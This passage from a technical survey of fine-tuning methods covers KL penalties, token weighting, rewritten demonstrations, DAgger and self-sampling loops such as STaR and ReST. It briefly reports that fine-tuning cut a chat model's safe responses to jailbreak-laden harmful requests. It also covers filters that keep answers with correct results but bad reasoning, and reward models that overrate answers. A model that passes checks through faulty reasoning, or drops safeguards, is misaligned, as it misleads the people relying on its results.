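| Fine-tuned model | Probabilities of "What", "The", "Paris" | KL at T = 1 | KL at T = 2.5 |
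|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers "The" | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Almost certain of "The" | 0.001, 0.998, 0.001 | 4.72 | 1.03 |

The higher temperature divides the penalty for the first change by 6.5, but the penalty for the second by only 4.6. It therefore leaves the model fairly free to change its first choice but still discourages it from ruling out everything else.

Daras and colleagues compared several penalties on Qwen3 1.7B, using about 21,000 general instruction examples. They chose the best setting for each of the other methods.

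| Training | Maths (MATH) | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.8 | 45.6 | 37.9 |
| Plain SFT | 24.3 | 36.3 | 58.8 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 35.0 | 45.6 | 41.8 |
| KL penalty at T = 1 | 35.1 | 43.8 | 49.2 |
| Ambient SFT | 40.4 | 43.8 | 52.3 |

The penalty on the weights preserved the old abilities largely by preventing the model from learning much. Ambient SFT did better, but it also lost some of the gain in following instructions, the main purpose of the training. The same happened with the four- and eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, while at 14 billion Ambient SFT and plain SFT tied on IFEval. Setting a separate temperature for each of the dataset's 21 sources nearly closed the gap in the smallest model and gave the two middle ones a slightly better IFEval score than plain SFT.

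On long reasoning demonstrations, the ordinary KL penalty lowered OLMo 3 7B's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 39.8 with plain SFT to 36.2. With Ambient SFT, the model scored 44.5. The base model had scored only 10.6, so keeping the fine-tuned model close to the base model's exact predictions was a poor aim.

Ambient SFT requires about 10 per cent more computation than plain SFT, because a quarter of the updates use the penalty, which needs the base model's predictions. The developer also has to keep a copy of the base model in memory and choose T and λ. The gains tend to be largest when demonstrations are scarce.

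### Giving less weight to unlikely tokens

Plain SFT changes the model most where the demonstrated token was unlikely. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, explain why this might be a problem by comparing SFT with RL, which weights the model's own samples by their reward. They show that SFT's update for a demonstrated answer y* equals the average, over answers y sampled from the model, of

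[1(y = y*) / π(y)] × ∇ ln π(y),

where 1(y = y*) is 1 if the sample matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, and ∇ ln π(y) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of y fastest. SFT thus resembles RL with a reward of 1 / π(y*) for reproducing the demonstration and no reward for anything else. If the model gives the demonstration a probability of 0.001, the reward is 1,000.

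The paper's method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), removes this factor by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability p. The software treats the multiplier as a constant when it computes the update, so training can't lower the loss simply by making p smaller. The derivative for the demonstrated token's logit changes from p − 1 to p(p − 1). At a probability of 0.01, it shrinks from −0.99 to −0.01. At 0.50, it only halves, from −0.50 to −0.25. Tokens that are already plausible under the model therefore have the most influence.

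Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 18.0 with plain SFT and to 31.6 with DFT. Changing the loss takes one line of code and almost no extra computation.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, propose a variant, TrimSFT, that also gives little weight to tokens the model has already mastered. It uses the gap Δ between the demonstrated token's logit and the highest logit of any other token. The weight is

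w = exp[−(Δ − 1.5)² / (2 × 0.8²)].

The weight is 1 when Δ is 1.5, meaning the demonstrated token is about 4.5 times as likely as the most likely alternative. It falls to 0.17 when the two are equally likely, and below 0.01 when the alternative's logit is higher by one or the demonstrated token's logit is higher by five.

After training on 20,000 solutions, the same Qwen model averaged 15.5 with plain SFT, 29.3 with DFT and 31.8 with TrimSFT. The opposite approach, giving more weight to unlikely tokens, lowered the score to 3.3. Jia and colleagues also tested ignoring only the unlikely tokens, which produced most of the benefit, and ignoring only the mastered ones, which was usually worse than plain SFT.

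These results come mostly from maths, and the gains were largest in models that were already good at it. Llama 3.2 3B, which solved hardly any of the problems to begin with, averaged only 4.7 with DFT, compared with 3.2 with plain SFT. The main experiments also measure success on the new task rather than the loss of other abilities. DFT can also weaken training on tokens the developer wants to teach, because these may be unlikely under the base model. If the base model gives the opening token of a refusal a probability of only 0.01, DFT reduces that token's weight in the loss to a hundredth of its weight in plain SFT.

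### Rewriting the demonstrations

Instead of ignoring unlikely wording, a developer can replace it. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, show the base model each prompt together with the demonstrated answer and ask it to write its own response, using that answer as a guide. For maths, a program checks whether the rewritten solution reaches the same result and otherwise keeps the original. Ordinary SFT on the new answers follows. (They call this self-distillation fine-tuning, but it differs from the later method known as SDFT, in which a teacher scores the model's answers during training.)

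They tested the method on Llama 2 7B Chat, using LoRA with and without rewriting. After plain SFT on GSM8K, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model in 23.4 per cent of comparisons, down from 66.0 per cent before. With rewritten solutions, the figure was 66.7 per cent, and the model also solved slightly more maths problems. Much of the drop after plain SFT probably came from a change in style, since GSM8K's solutions are short and GPT-4 was comparing answers to general questions.

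Rewriting also partly preserved safety. The original chat model responded safely to 88.8 per cent of harmful requests that included text designed to defeat its safeguards. This fell to 26.5 per cent after SFT on Dolly's original answers, and to 72.7 per cent after SFT on the rewritten ones. Rewriting requires generating one answer per demonstration, and it can lose some of what the demonstrations teach, as it did in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments.

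A rewritten answer may still be unlikely under the base model, because the model saw the demonstration when writing it. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) aims for answers the base model might have written without any help. Its target is the base model's distribution, restricted to answers equivalent to the demonstration. As in the earlier example with four answers, this is the policy closest to the base model among those that are always correct. Sampling from the base model and discarding wrong answers would also work, except on problems the model almost never solves.

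Their method starts from a rewritten answer and improves it in small steps:

1. Pick a random position in the current answer and delete everything after it.
2. Let the model write a new ending, with the demonstration in the prompt.
3. Compute the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old one's under the base model without the demonstration, and correct it for how easily step 2 produces each of them.
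4. Accept the new answer with a probability equal to this ratio, or always if the ratio is above 1.

If the corrected ratio is 0.5, for instance, the method keeps the new answer half the time. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample from directly. Karan and colleagues prove that a step never moves the data further from the base model, as measured by KL(data, base), as long as the rewritten answers remain equivalent to the demonstration. In practice, they rely on the prompt to keep the answers equivalent.

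The experiments used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, with demonstrations from GPT-5 for chemistry and from an existing dataset for medicine. The measure of old abilities is the average score on five tests of maths, science and general knowledge.

| Training data | Chemistry | Old abilities | Medicine | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.3 | 59.7 | 35.3 | 59.7 |
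| Original demonstrations | 61.8 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 35.3 |
| Rewritten once | 61.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 |
| Rewritten in steps | 66.0 | 58.6 | 45.8 | 51.6 |

In chemistry, the additional steps improved both learning and retention. In medicine, one rewrite had already achieved nearly all of the improvement, and the model still lost about eight points on its old abilities. The step-by-step method also takes a lot of compute. For an answer of T tokens, built up in blocks of B tokens with N steps per block, it generates about N T² / (4B) tokens. With the settings in the paper, an answer of the maximum length, 1,856 tokens, takes well over 100,000. The developer has to run the method only once per dataset, but the resulting data suits only one model. A Qwen model did badly when it trained on data adapted to OLMo.

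### The target behind each loss

Penalties, token weights and rewritten demonstrations look quite different, but Xie and colleagues show that all of them change the distribution that the model learns to match. They write this target as

Q = γ × (all probability on the observed token) + (1 − γ) × (a distribution over alternatives).

Plain SFT has γ = 1, so its target gives other tokens no probability. A KL penalty at T = 1 has γ = 1 / (1 + λ) and distributes the remaining probability according to the base model. DFT sets γ to the observed token's probability under the current model and distributes the rest according to that same model. Rewriting the demonstrations keeps γ at 1 but changes the observed token. For the question about France, where the demonstrated first word is "The", the targets at the start of training are as follows.

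| Method | γ | Target for "What", "The", "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| KL penalty with λ = 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.175, 0.80, 0.025 |
| DFT | 0.20 | 0.56, 0.36, 0.08 |
| Rewritten answer that begins with "Paris" | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

DFT's target is the closest to the base model's 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, but it changes during training. Once the model gives "The" a probability of 0.60, γ is also 0.60 and the target for "The" rises to 0.84. DFT therefore slows the learning of unlikely tokens but doesn't pull the model back afterwards, whereas the KL penalty's alternatives stay fixed. Rewriting doesn't pull the model back either, so many epochs on rewritten answers can still make it overconfident.

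Each of these methods also treats the base model's predictions as evidence about what the answer should be. Xie and colleagues point out that the model can assign a demonstrated token a low probability either because the wording is a poor choice or because the model lacks knowledge it needs. Their method draws alternatives to doubtful tokens partly from a teacher model, so that these tokens still provide some guidance, but this requires a suitable teacher.

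### Using the base model to give the final answer

A developer who still has the base model can also leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and use both models to answer each question. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) have the fine-tuned model answer first. The base model then receives the question and this answer, with an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the reply that the user sees.

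Fine-tuning lowered scores on general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points across the 19 models tested. Eight of the models were fine-tuned for maths, eight for programming and three to estimate the nutritional content of meals. The nutrition models, for example, had learned their output format so thoroughly that one responded to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Both in sequence |
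|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths models) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval (maths models) | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Live programming problems (programming models) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Recognising that a message isn't about food (nutrition models) | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

The combination can also handle requests that need both kinds of ability, such as estimating the nutrients in a meal and replying in the user's own language. The combination works through text alone, so it needs no access to the weights or the training data.

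But the developer now has to run two models, which answer every request one after the other. Small base models sometimes fail at the second step. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model often returned only the final result of a maths problem and ignored instructions about how to present it. None of the 11 benchmarks contains harmful requests, so a developer should test whether the base model still refuses when its prompt already includes a harmful answer.

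### Choosing a remedy

No study has compared all these remedies on the same model and data, so the choice depends mainly on what the developer has available.

| Situation | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| Too little memory to train every weight | LoRA, with several ranks and learning rates |
| Prompts from earlier training are available | Replay of the model's own best answers to them |
| No earlier data at all | Replay of text the model generates unprompted, with a KL penalty |
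| Few demonstrations, and memory for a second copy of the model | Ambient SFT |
| No extra computation, and a task the model can partly do already | DFT or TrimSFT |
| Answers that a program or another model can check | One rewrite of each demonstration, and the step-by-step method if that isn't enough |
| Only a finished fine-tuned model and its base | The fine-tuned model's answer as context for the base model |

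Many of these methods can be combined, as Yang and colleagues did with LoRA and rewriting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) combined LoRA with a penalty on its added weights and found that the penalty improved the balance between learning and forgetting.

Replay is the safest choice when the demonstrations teach something the base model would rarely do, such as a new kind of refusal. It leaves the loss on those demonstrations unchanged, while token weights and KL penalties would weaken the training toward the new behavior.

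## Training a model on its own selected answers

The remedies in the previous section all train the model on a fixed dataset, even when the base model has reworded it first. A developer can instead sample new answers from the model as it learns, keep the good ones and train on those. An imitator gets into situations that its demonstrator never showed, which gave robotics researchers a reason to collect data this way long before anyone applied the method to language models.

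### How an imitator's errors build up

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies programs that learn to act by copying an expert. Suppose a program chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert reaches. A mistake can take the program somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to copy and may be wrong at every remaining step. Over T steps, if the loss at each step is at most 1, the program's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the excess would be at most about εT.

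An example by Kääriäinen uses teacher forcing, as SFT does. In it, one wrong output makes all later ones wrong until a second error cancels the first. If the model errs 0.1 per cent of the time when the previous output is correct, it averages 0.1 errors per 100 steps under teacher forcing, but 4.7 when it has to continue from its own outputs.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

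1. The expert performs the task, and the program learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The program performs the task itself, with all its mistakes.
3. The expert labels each situation the program reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The program trains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

Let u be the most that a single mistake can lower the total score if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger's total score falls short of the expert's by at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in situations the program itself reaches. This bound grows linearly with T as long as the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If a mistake can't be undone, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

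In a racing game with a person as the expert, ordinary imitation did not improve when the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to get back from the edge of the track. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the program no longer fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger helped less in reading handwritten words, where the previous letter was the only input that depended on the program's earlier output. Accuracy was 83.6 per cent with teacher forcing and 85.5 per cent with DAgger.

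Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a fixed dataset can work much better than the T² bound suggests, provided that the imitator minimises the SFT loss. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. The imitator then stays on the expert's path until their first disagreement, so the probability of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. The reward lost is at most this probability times R, the largest possible total reward. Because the SFT loss adds up over the whole sequence, minimising it limits the probability of any disagreement directly. With n demonstrations, the loss of reward is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

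8R ln(2N / δ) / n,

where N is the number of different policies the imitator could have learned. R grows at most in proportion to the length. Length doesn't enter the formula in any other way if the same weights choose the action at every step, as they do in a language model. Foster and colleagues also prove that without further assumptions no method can improve on this dependence on length, even if it can question the expert during training.

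The result assumes that the imitator can represent the expert's policy exactly. A small model copying a much larger one may not be able to, and the simple linear controller in the racing game probably couldn't. The formula also requires an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. If the expert chooses at random among several actions, as a human writer in effect does, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length, and questioning the expert doesn't remove this difficulty in general. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make imitation worse. Their results on text generation were similar but less clear.

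Compounding error is a risk of SFT, but fixed demonstrations won't necessarily fail on long answers. DAgger would also take a lot of work to apply to a language model, since the expert would have to supply the right next token at every point in the model's own answers. Judging a finished answer takes much less work.

### The loop and its main versions

Iterative self-sampling needs only such judgements. Each round has four steps:

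1. The current model generates one or more answers to each prompt.
2. A program, or a reward model trained on human preferences, scores them.
3. The developer keeps the answers that are correct or have the highest scores.
4. Ordinary SFT on these answers produces the model for the next round.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used the loop to teach a six-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, to reason in words. They had thousands of questions with known answers but only about ten examples of written reasoning, which they put in the prompt. The model generated reasoning and an answer for each question, and they kept the reasoning if the answer was right. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6 per cent when only prompted with the examples and 60.0 after SFT on answers without reasoning. The basic loop raised the score to 68.8 per cent, and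 adding hints for the questions the model got wrong raised it to 72.5, close to the 73.0 of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger.

Each round of STaR samples from the latest model, but the training in step 4 always starts from the original weights. Zelikman and colleagues say they do this "to avoid overfitting". If training continued from the latest weights, every round would train the model again on many of the same easy solutions.

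When no program can check the answers, a reward model can rank them. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) sample K answers to each prompt, train the current model on the one with the highest reward, and repeat with new prompts. They wanted an alternative to PPO, the RL algorithm then in common use, which was unstable and had to hold four models in memory at once. RAFT can generate, score and train in separate steps, with only one model loaded at a time. Because it only compares answers to the same prompt, the scale of the rewards doesn't matter.

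RAFT continues from the latest weights, so the model can drift further with every round. Dong and colleagues offer an optional penalty, which ranks the answers by

reward − β ln [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where π₀ is the initial model and β sets the strength. Suppose β is 0.1 and one answer has a reward of 0.9 but has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start. Its adjusted score is 0.6. An answer with a reward of 0.8 and an unchanged probability would win.

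ReST, which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced in 2023 for machine translation, trains several times on each batch of samples, keeping only answers above a minimum reward that rises each time. It also continues from the latest weights and mixes in human-written answers. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) simplified this for problems whose solutions are either right or wrong. Its version, ReST-EM, leaves out the human-written answers and restarts training from the base model in every round.

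They made the second change to limit drift, and tested it on programming problems with a small PaLM 2 model. Continuing and restarting gave similar scores on the kind of problem in the training data, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark. This is direct evidence that restarting protects abilities outside the training data, though it comes from one model and one pair of tasks.

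Meta used the loop to train the Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), each version learned from the best of K answers by the previous version, as scored by the latest reward model. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, although the models were improving overall. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data. The paper reports that this solved the problem, but gives no figures. Meta started each version from the base model, so restarting evidently isn't enough to prevent such losses. If the second version rarely wrote good rhymes, the third had few to learn from, whatever weights it started with.

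| Method | Answers per prompt | Answers kept | Weights at the start of a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One, and a second with a hint if the first is wrong | Those with the right result | Original |
| RAFT | K | The one with the highest reward | Latest |
| ReST | Many | Those above a rising threshold | Latest |
| ReST-EM | 32 (maths) or 64 (code) | Up to ten correct ones | Original |
| Llama 2, later versions | K | The best from all rounds | Original |

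Developers have continued to use this kind of selection. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports typically sampling 10 to 30 answers per prompt and keeping the one the reward model ranked highest. The samples usually came from the best checkpoint of the previous round, but sometimes from the checkpoint that was best at a particular skill.

Several rounds seem to work better than one large round, up to a point. Singh and colleagues generated three times the usual number of solutions from the base PaLM 2-L model and trained on them once. The resulting model solved 40.3 per cent of test problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 41.0 per cent after two ordinary rounds and 41.9 per cent after three. On APPS, a programming dataset with only 2,342 training problems, test accuracy fell in the second round while training accuracy kept rising. Generating new answers to the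 same prompts doesn't prevent overfitting, so the developer needs held-out prompts to decide how many rounds to run.

### Why filtering keeps the model close to its starting point

Suppose that a share p of the base model's answers to a prompt is correct. Discarding the wrong ones leaves the distribution

q(y) = π₀(y) / p for correct answers, and 0 for the rest.

Every remaining answer is 1/p times as likely as before, so

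KL(q, base) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / π₀(y)] = ln (1/p).

Now take any other policy r that is always correct. Since π₀(y) = p q(y) for every correct answer,

KL(r, base) = Σ r(y) ln [r(y) / (p q(y))] = KL(r, q) + ln (1/p).

A KL divergence is never negative, and KL(r, q) is zero only if r and q are identical. So no always-correct policy is closer to the base model than q, as measured by KL(new, base).

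In the earlier example with four answers, p is 0.5, which accounts for the 0.69 nats. The demonstrator's answer has probability 0.10 under q, so copying it adds ln 10, or 2.30 nats, for a total of 3.0. This addition comes entirely from the demonstrator's preference among correct answers.

Filtering by correctness also has a natural stopping point. If the model learned q exactly, all its answers would be correct, and a second round would change nothing. Choosing the best of K answers has no such limit. If no two answers have the same score, a policy that always gives the best of K lies

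ln K − (K − 1)/K

nats from the base model, whatever the scores measure. That is 1.40 nats for K = 10 and 2.43 for K = 30. But a model that has learned to give the best of ten answers, and then learns from the best of ten of its own, ends up giving the best of 100 of the original answers. It is then 3.6 nats away, and after a third round 5.9. Selection by a reward model thus gives a developer more reason to limit the number of rounds or add a penalty like RAFT's.

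These formulas describe a model that learns the selected distribution perfectly, but in practice the model trains on only a few samples from it. A model that trains for several epochs on a single correct answer to each prompt may learn to reproduce that answer, which moves it much further from the base model than ln (1/p), just as copying a demonstrator would. The proof also gives no guarantee about KL(base, new), the direction used in *RL's Razor*. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether training a model on its own answers prevents forgetting.

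### How much forgetting they prevent

Chen and colleagues compared SFT on a larger model's correct answers with two RL algorithms. REINFORCE multiplies the update for each sampled answer by its reward, which here was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is therefore essentially SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new samples for every update. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group of five, so it also lowers the probability of wrong answers.

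They trained each model separately to follow instructions (IFEval), answer general knowledge questions (MMLU) and combine given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). In each cell, the first number is the gain on the trained task and the second is the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and method | Knowledge | Instructions | Arithmetic |
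|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 8.6 / −0.1 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 6.4 / −0.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

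SFT improved instruction following the most for both models, but it always reduced their other abilities more than RL did. On the knowledge task, Llama gained 11.1 points with SFT and lost 38.5 elsewhere, while with GRPO it gained 14.6 and lost nothing. SFT also damaged ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, Llama's win rate was 41.6 per cent before training. It fell to 11.6 after SFT on the knowledge task and to zero after SFT on arithmetic, but stayed between 41.2 and 43.1 after RL on any of the three tasks. The win rate of zero suggests that the model had started to treat every request as an arithmetic problem, so it may have kept some conversational ability that it no longer used.

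GRPO differs from SFT in more than its data, so Chen and colleagues tested the other differences. Removing GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the initial model made little difference to learning or forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Comparing rewards within a group doesn't explain the low forgetting either, because models trained with REINFORCE, which lacks this comparison, also forgot little. But the comparison does affect learning: Llama gained 60.4 points in arithmetic with GRPO and only 7.5 with REINFORCE, which learns nothing from wrong answers.

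The source of the answers is therefore the most likely explanation. REINFORCE may have caused little forgetting partly because it taught the models little, though Llama's gain on the knowledge task was not far below its gain from SFT. Later studies question whether Chen and colleagues gave SFT suitable settings. The section on choosing between the two kinds of data discusses this dispute.

### A model with two humps

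These results contradict the common intuition that RL would abandon old behaviour more readily than SFT. That intuition comes from the fact that RL minimises the reverse KL, which lets a model settle on one part of the target distribution, while SFT minimises the forward KL.

Chen and colleagues examined this with one-dimensional bell curves instead of language models. The target distribution has a large hump on the left for old knowledge and a smaller one on the right for the new task. They measured how much of each hump the trained distribution covered, and stopped training when coverage of the new-task hump had risen by 0.9.

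At first, the trained distribution had only one hump, which started over the old knowledge and had to move away from it to reach the new task. The intuition was correct in this case, as coverage of the old hump fell by 0.64 with the forward KL and by 0.70 with the reverse KL.

They then gave the model's distribution two humps, a large one over the old knowledge and a smaller one partway to the new task. With the reverse KL, the smaller hump moved to the target and the larger one stayed almost unchanged. The forward KL first stretched the smaller hump and then took probability from the larger one, which lost 0.12 of its coverage. A lower learning rate avoided this loss, but the model failed to learn the new task.

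The second case is probably the better comparison, because a language model can already do many different things. But when Chen and colleagues started the smaller hump further from the target, the reverse KL caused forgetting too. The advantage of training on a model's own answers may therefore shrink when the model can hardly do the new task.

### How fresh the answers must be

Generating answers for every update is slow, so Chen and colleagues tested faster schedules. In the simplest, they had the initial model write five answers to each prompt, then trained it on the correct ones for two epochs. This caused severe forgetting. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the forgetting, but the model then didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs.

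Sampling again at the start of each epoch worked much better. On instructions and on knowledge questions, two Qwen models trained this way were at least as accurate as with SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no more forgetting than with GRPO. Resampling also gives the model more distinct answers to train on, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of fresh answers from that of varied ones. In another test, models learned slightly less from SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run than from GRPO, and forgot only slightly more. A developer who has already run RL on a model could reuse the samples from that run for SFT.

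Other tasks may need new samples more often than once an epoch. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to shorten the reasoning of two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They started from GRPO's update and removed the penalty for drift, the comparison within the group and the scaling of that comparison. They gave a reward of 1 to correct answers of at most 3,500 tokens and 0 to all others, so the remaining update has the same form as SFT on the answers that pass. They sampled new answers for every update.

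| Model | Average accuracy before | After | Average tokens before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0 | 59.9 | 10,178 | 2,186 |
| 7 billion parameters | 73.3 | 72.8 | 8,199 | 2,454 |

Training took about 30 per cent as long as an RL method with the same length limit. But when answers were sampled for 50 updates at a time, and this was repeated seven times, the larger model's answers became only modestly shorter and its accuracy on maths problems fell substantially.

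One study measured the loss of other abilities and the other measured accuracy on the trained skill, so they don't directly conflict. Still, Chen's epochs covered 12,000 or more prompts, so those models probably made at least as many updates between samplings as the other study's models did. How often to sample evidently depends on the task. A developer can start by sampling once per epoch and sample more often if accuracy falls.

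Zhao and colleagues also found that a detail as small as how the loss is scaled for length can ruin the training. When they divided each answer's loss by that answer's length, tokens in short answers got more weight, and both accuracy and answer length fell almost to zero after about 250 updates. Dividing by the length of the longest answer in the batch prevented this.

### Prompts the model can't answer

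A model trained on its own samples can learn only what it already does at least occasionally. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 32 samples will contain no correct solution about 72 per cent of the time, and the problem then contributes nothing to the training. Easy problems produce many correct solutions, so Singh and colleagues kept at most ten per problem.

Zelikman and colleagues found that the basic loop stops improving once the model solves no new training problems. The model also needs some initial ability, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on addition. For unsolved problems, they showed the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it. They removed this hint from the prompt before training, as if the model had found the solution unaided. With hints, GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1 per cent to 32 per cent after one round.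 Without them, it had to become good at short sums before it made progress on longer ones. Hints helped much less on GSM8K, where accuracy was 10.1 per cent without them and 10.7 per cent with them.

The same approach can produce behaviour that a model rarely shows by default. In later rounds of training Llama 3, Meta used system messages to steer the sampled answers towards the right tone, style or format. *Llama 2* describes a related method for instructions that should apply to a whole conversation, such as "act as Napoleon". Early versions of the model stopped following these after a few turns. Meta attached the instruction to every user message while sampling, then removed it from all but the first message before training, and left the earlier replies out of the loss. The trained model followed such instructions for more than 20 turns. It could also follow an instruction that wasn't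 in the training data, to always answer in haiku.

Answers the model writes with a hint are further from what it would have written without one, so training on them protects less against drift. If the model can't produce a good answer even with a hint, the developer needs demonstrations from another source before self-sampling can help.

### Good scores for bad answers

A filter that checks only the final answer also keeps solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Suppose a model reasons correctly 40 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses among five options. It guesses the right answer in 12 per cent of cases, so 23 per cent of the solutions that pass the filter contain bad reasoning. With two options, the figure is 43 per cent.

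On CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues found correct answers supported by faulty reasoning, such as repeating the question and asserting that an option fitted it. Sampling at higher temperatures made such cases more common. In arithmetic, the written working became meaningless after several rounds and the model stopped improving. Hints that reveal the answer carry the same risk, because the model can write faulty reasoning that ends at that answer. Singh and colleagues left hints out of ReST-EM because, in early tests, hints greatly increased the number of solutions with faulty reasoning and correct answers.

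The filter can still improve reasoning on average. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The participants were 30 per cent more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the original model's. But a developer who cares about the reasoning should read a sample of the accepted answers or have another model check them, particularly when the task has few possible results.

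The reward model in Dong and colleagues' experiments agreed with human preferences on about 75 per cent of held-out pairs. The answer that a reward model scores highest out of K may be the best one, or the one whose quality it overestimates most, and overestimation is more likely to matter as K grows. Meta scored its Llama 2 models with a second reward model, trained on a wider range of data, and found no sign that the two reward models had begun to disagree. One advantage of self-sampling over RL is that the selected answers form an ordinary dataset, which people can inspect before training.

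Keeping only successful answers can also affect a model's confidence. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR-style training often makes calibration much worse. A likely reason is that the training data never shows the model being wrong, so it contains no examples of uncertainty.

### Shrinking variety and model collapse

Each round of training uses data from the model that the previous round produced, so any loss of variety carries over. One cause of this loss is sampling at a temperature below 1. Suppose a model has two correct one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the first answer makes up 69 per cent of the data. If the model learns this distribution and the developer samples at 0.5 again, the share rises to 84 per cent, and a third round raises it to 96 per cent. This may be why Zhao and colleagues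 found that training remained stable only at a temperature of 1. Lower temperatures made the answers far too short and reduced accuracy, while temperatures of 1.2 and above made the loss rise without limit.

Chance also reduces variety, even when the developer samples at a temperature of 1. Suppose a developer draws n answers to a prompt and the model learns their exact proportions. On average, the probability of each answer stays the same. But the probability that two of the model's answers differ, which is 1 − C in terms of the collision probability C from earlier, shrinks in expectation to

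(1 − 1/n) × (1 − C).

With ten answers per round, each round removes a tenth of the remaining variety, so about 65 per cent is gone after ten rounds. Rare answers disappear first. An answer with a probability of 0.05 has a 60 per cent chance of not appearing among the ten. If it doesn't appear, a model that has learned the exact proportions of those ten will never produce it again.

Researchers call this process model collapse when models train on earlier models' output. The formula describes the case without selection, where nothing corrects the errors that accumulate. A filter for correctness keeps wrong answers out of the data, but it can't bring back a correct answer that the model no longer produces. Once nearly all the model's answers pass the filter, further rounds are almost the same as training on unselected output. Real models don't learn the exact proportions of answers in their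 data, and what they learn from one prompt affects their answers to others, so they should lose variety more slowly than the formula predicts.

A few rounds of training on selected answers need not do visible harm. Singh and colleagues gave PaLM 2-L up to K attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, so varied attempts could raise the score. After ReST-EM, the model did better than the base model at every K they tried, although its lead was usually largest with a single attempt. Taking the most common result among 64 attempts solved 48.8 per cent of MATH problems after training, up from 44.0 per cent before. Zhao and colleagues trained models to keep their reasoning short, and over repeated attempts these models solved at least as many problems as before.

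Measurements on problems with one right answer are weak evidence about open-ended writing, where the reward model's scores did not reveal that Llama 2 had become worse at rhyming. The developer should therefore keep good answers from earlier rounds, include several per prompt, and check skills that the score doesn't cover. Meta also had to raise the sampling temperature during training because the model's answers had become less varied. For a Llama 2 model after RL, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3.

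## Learning from a teacher's scores on the model's own answers

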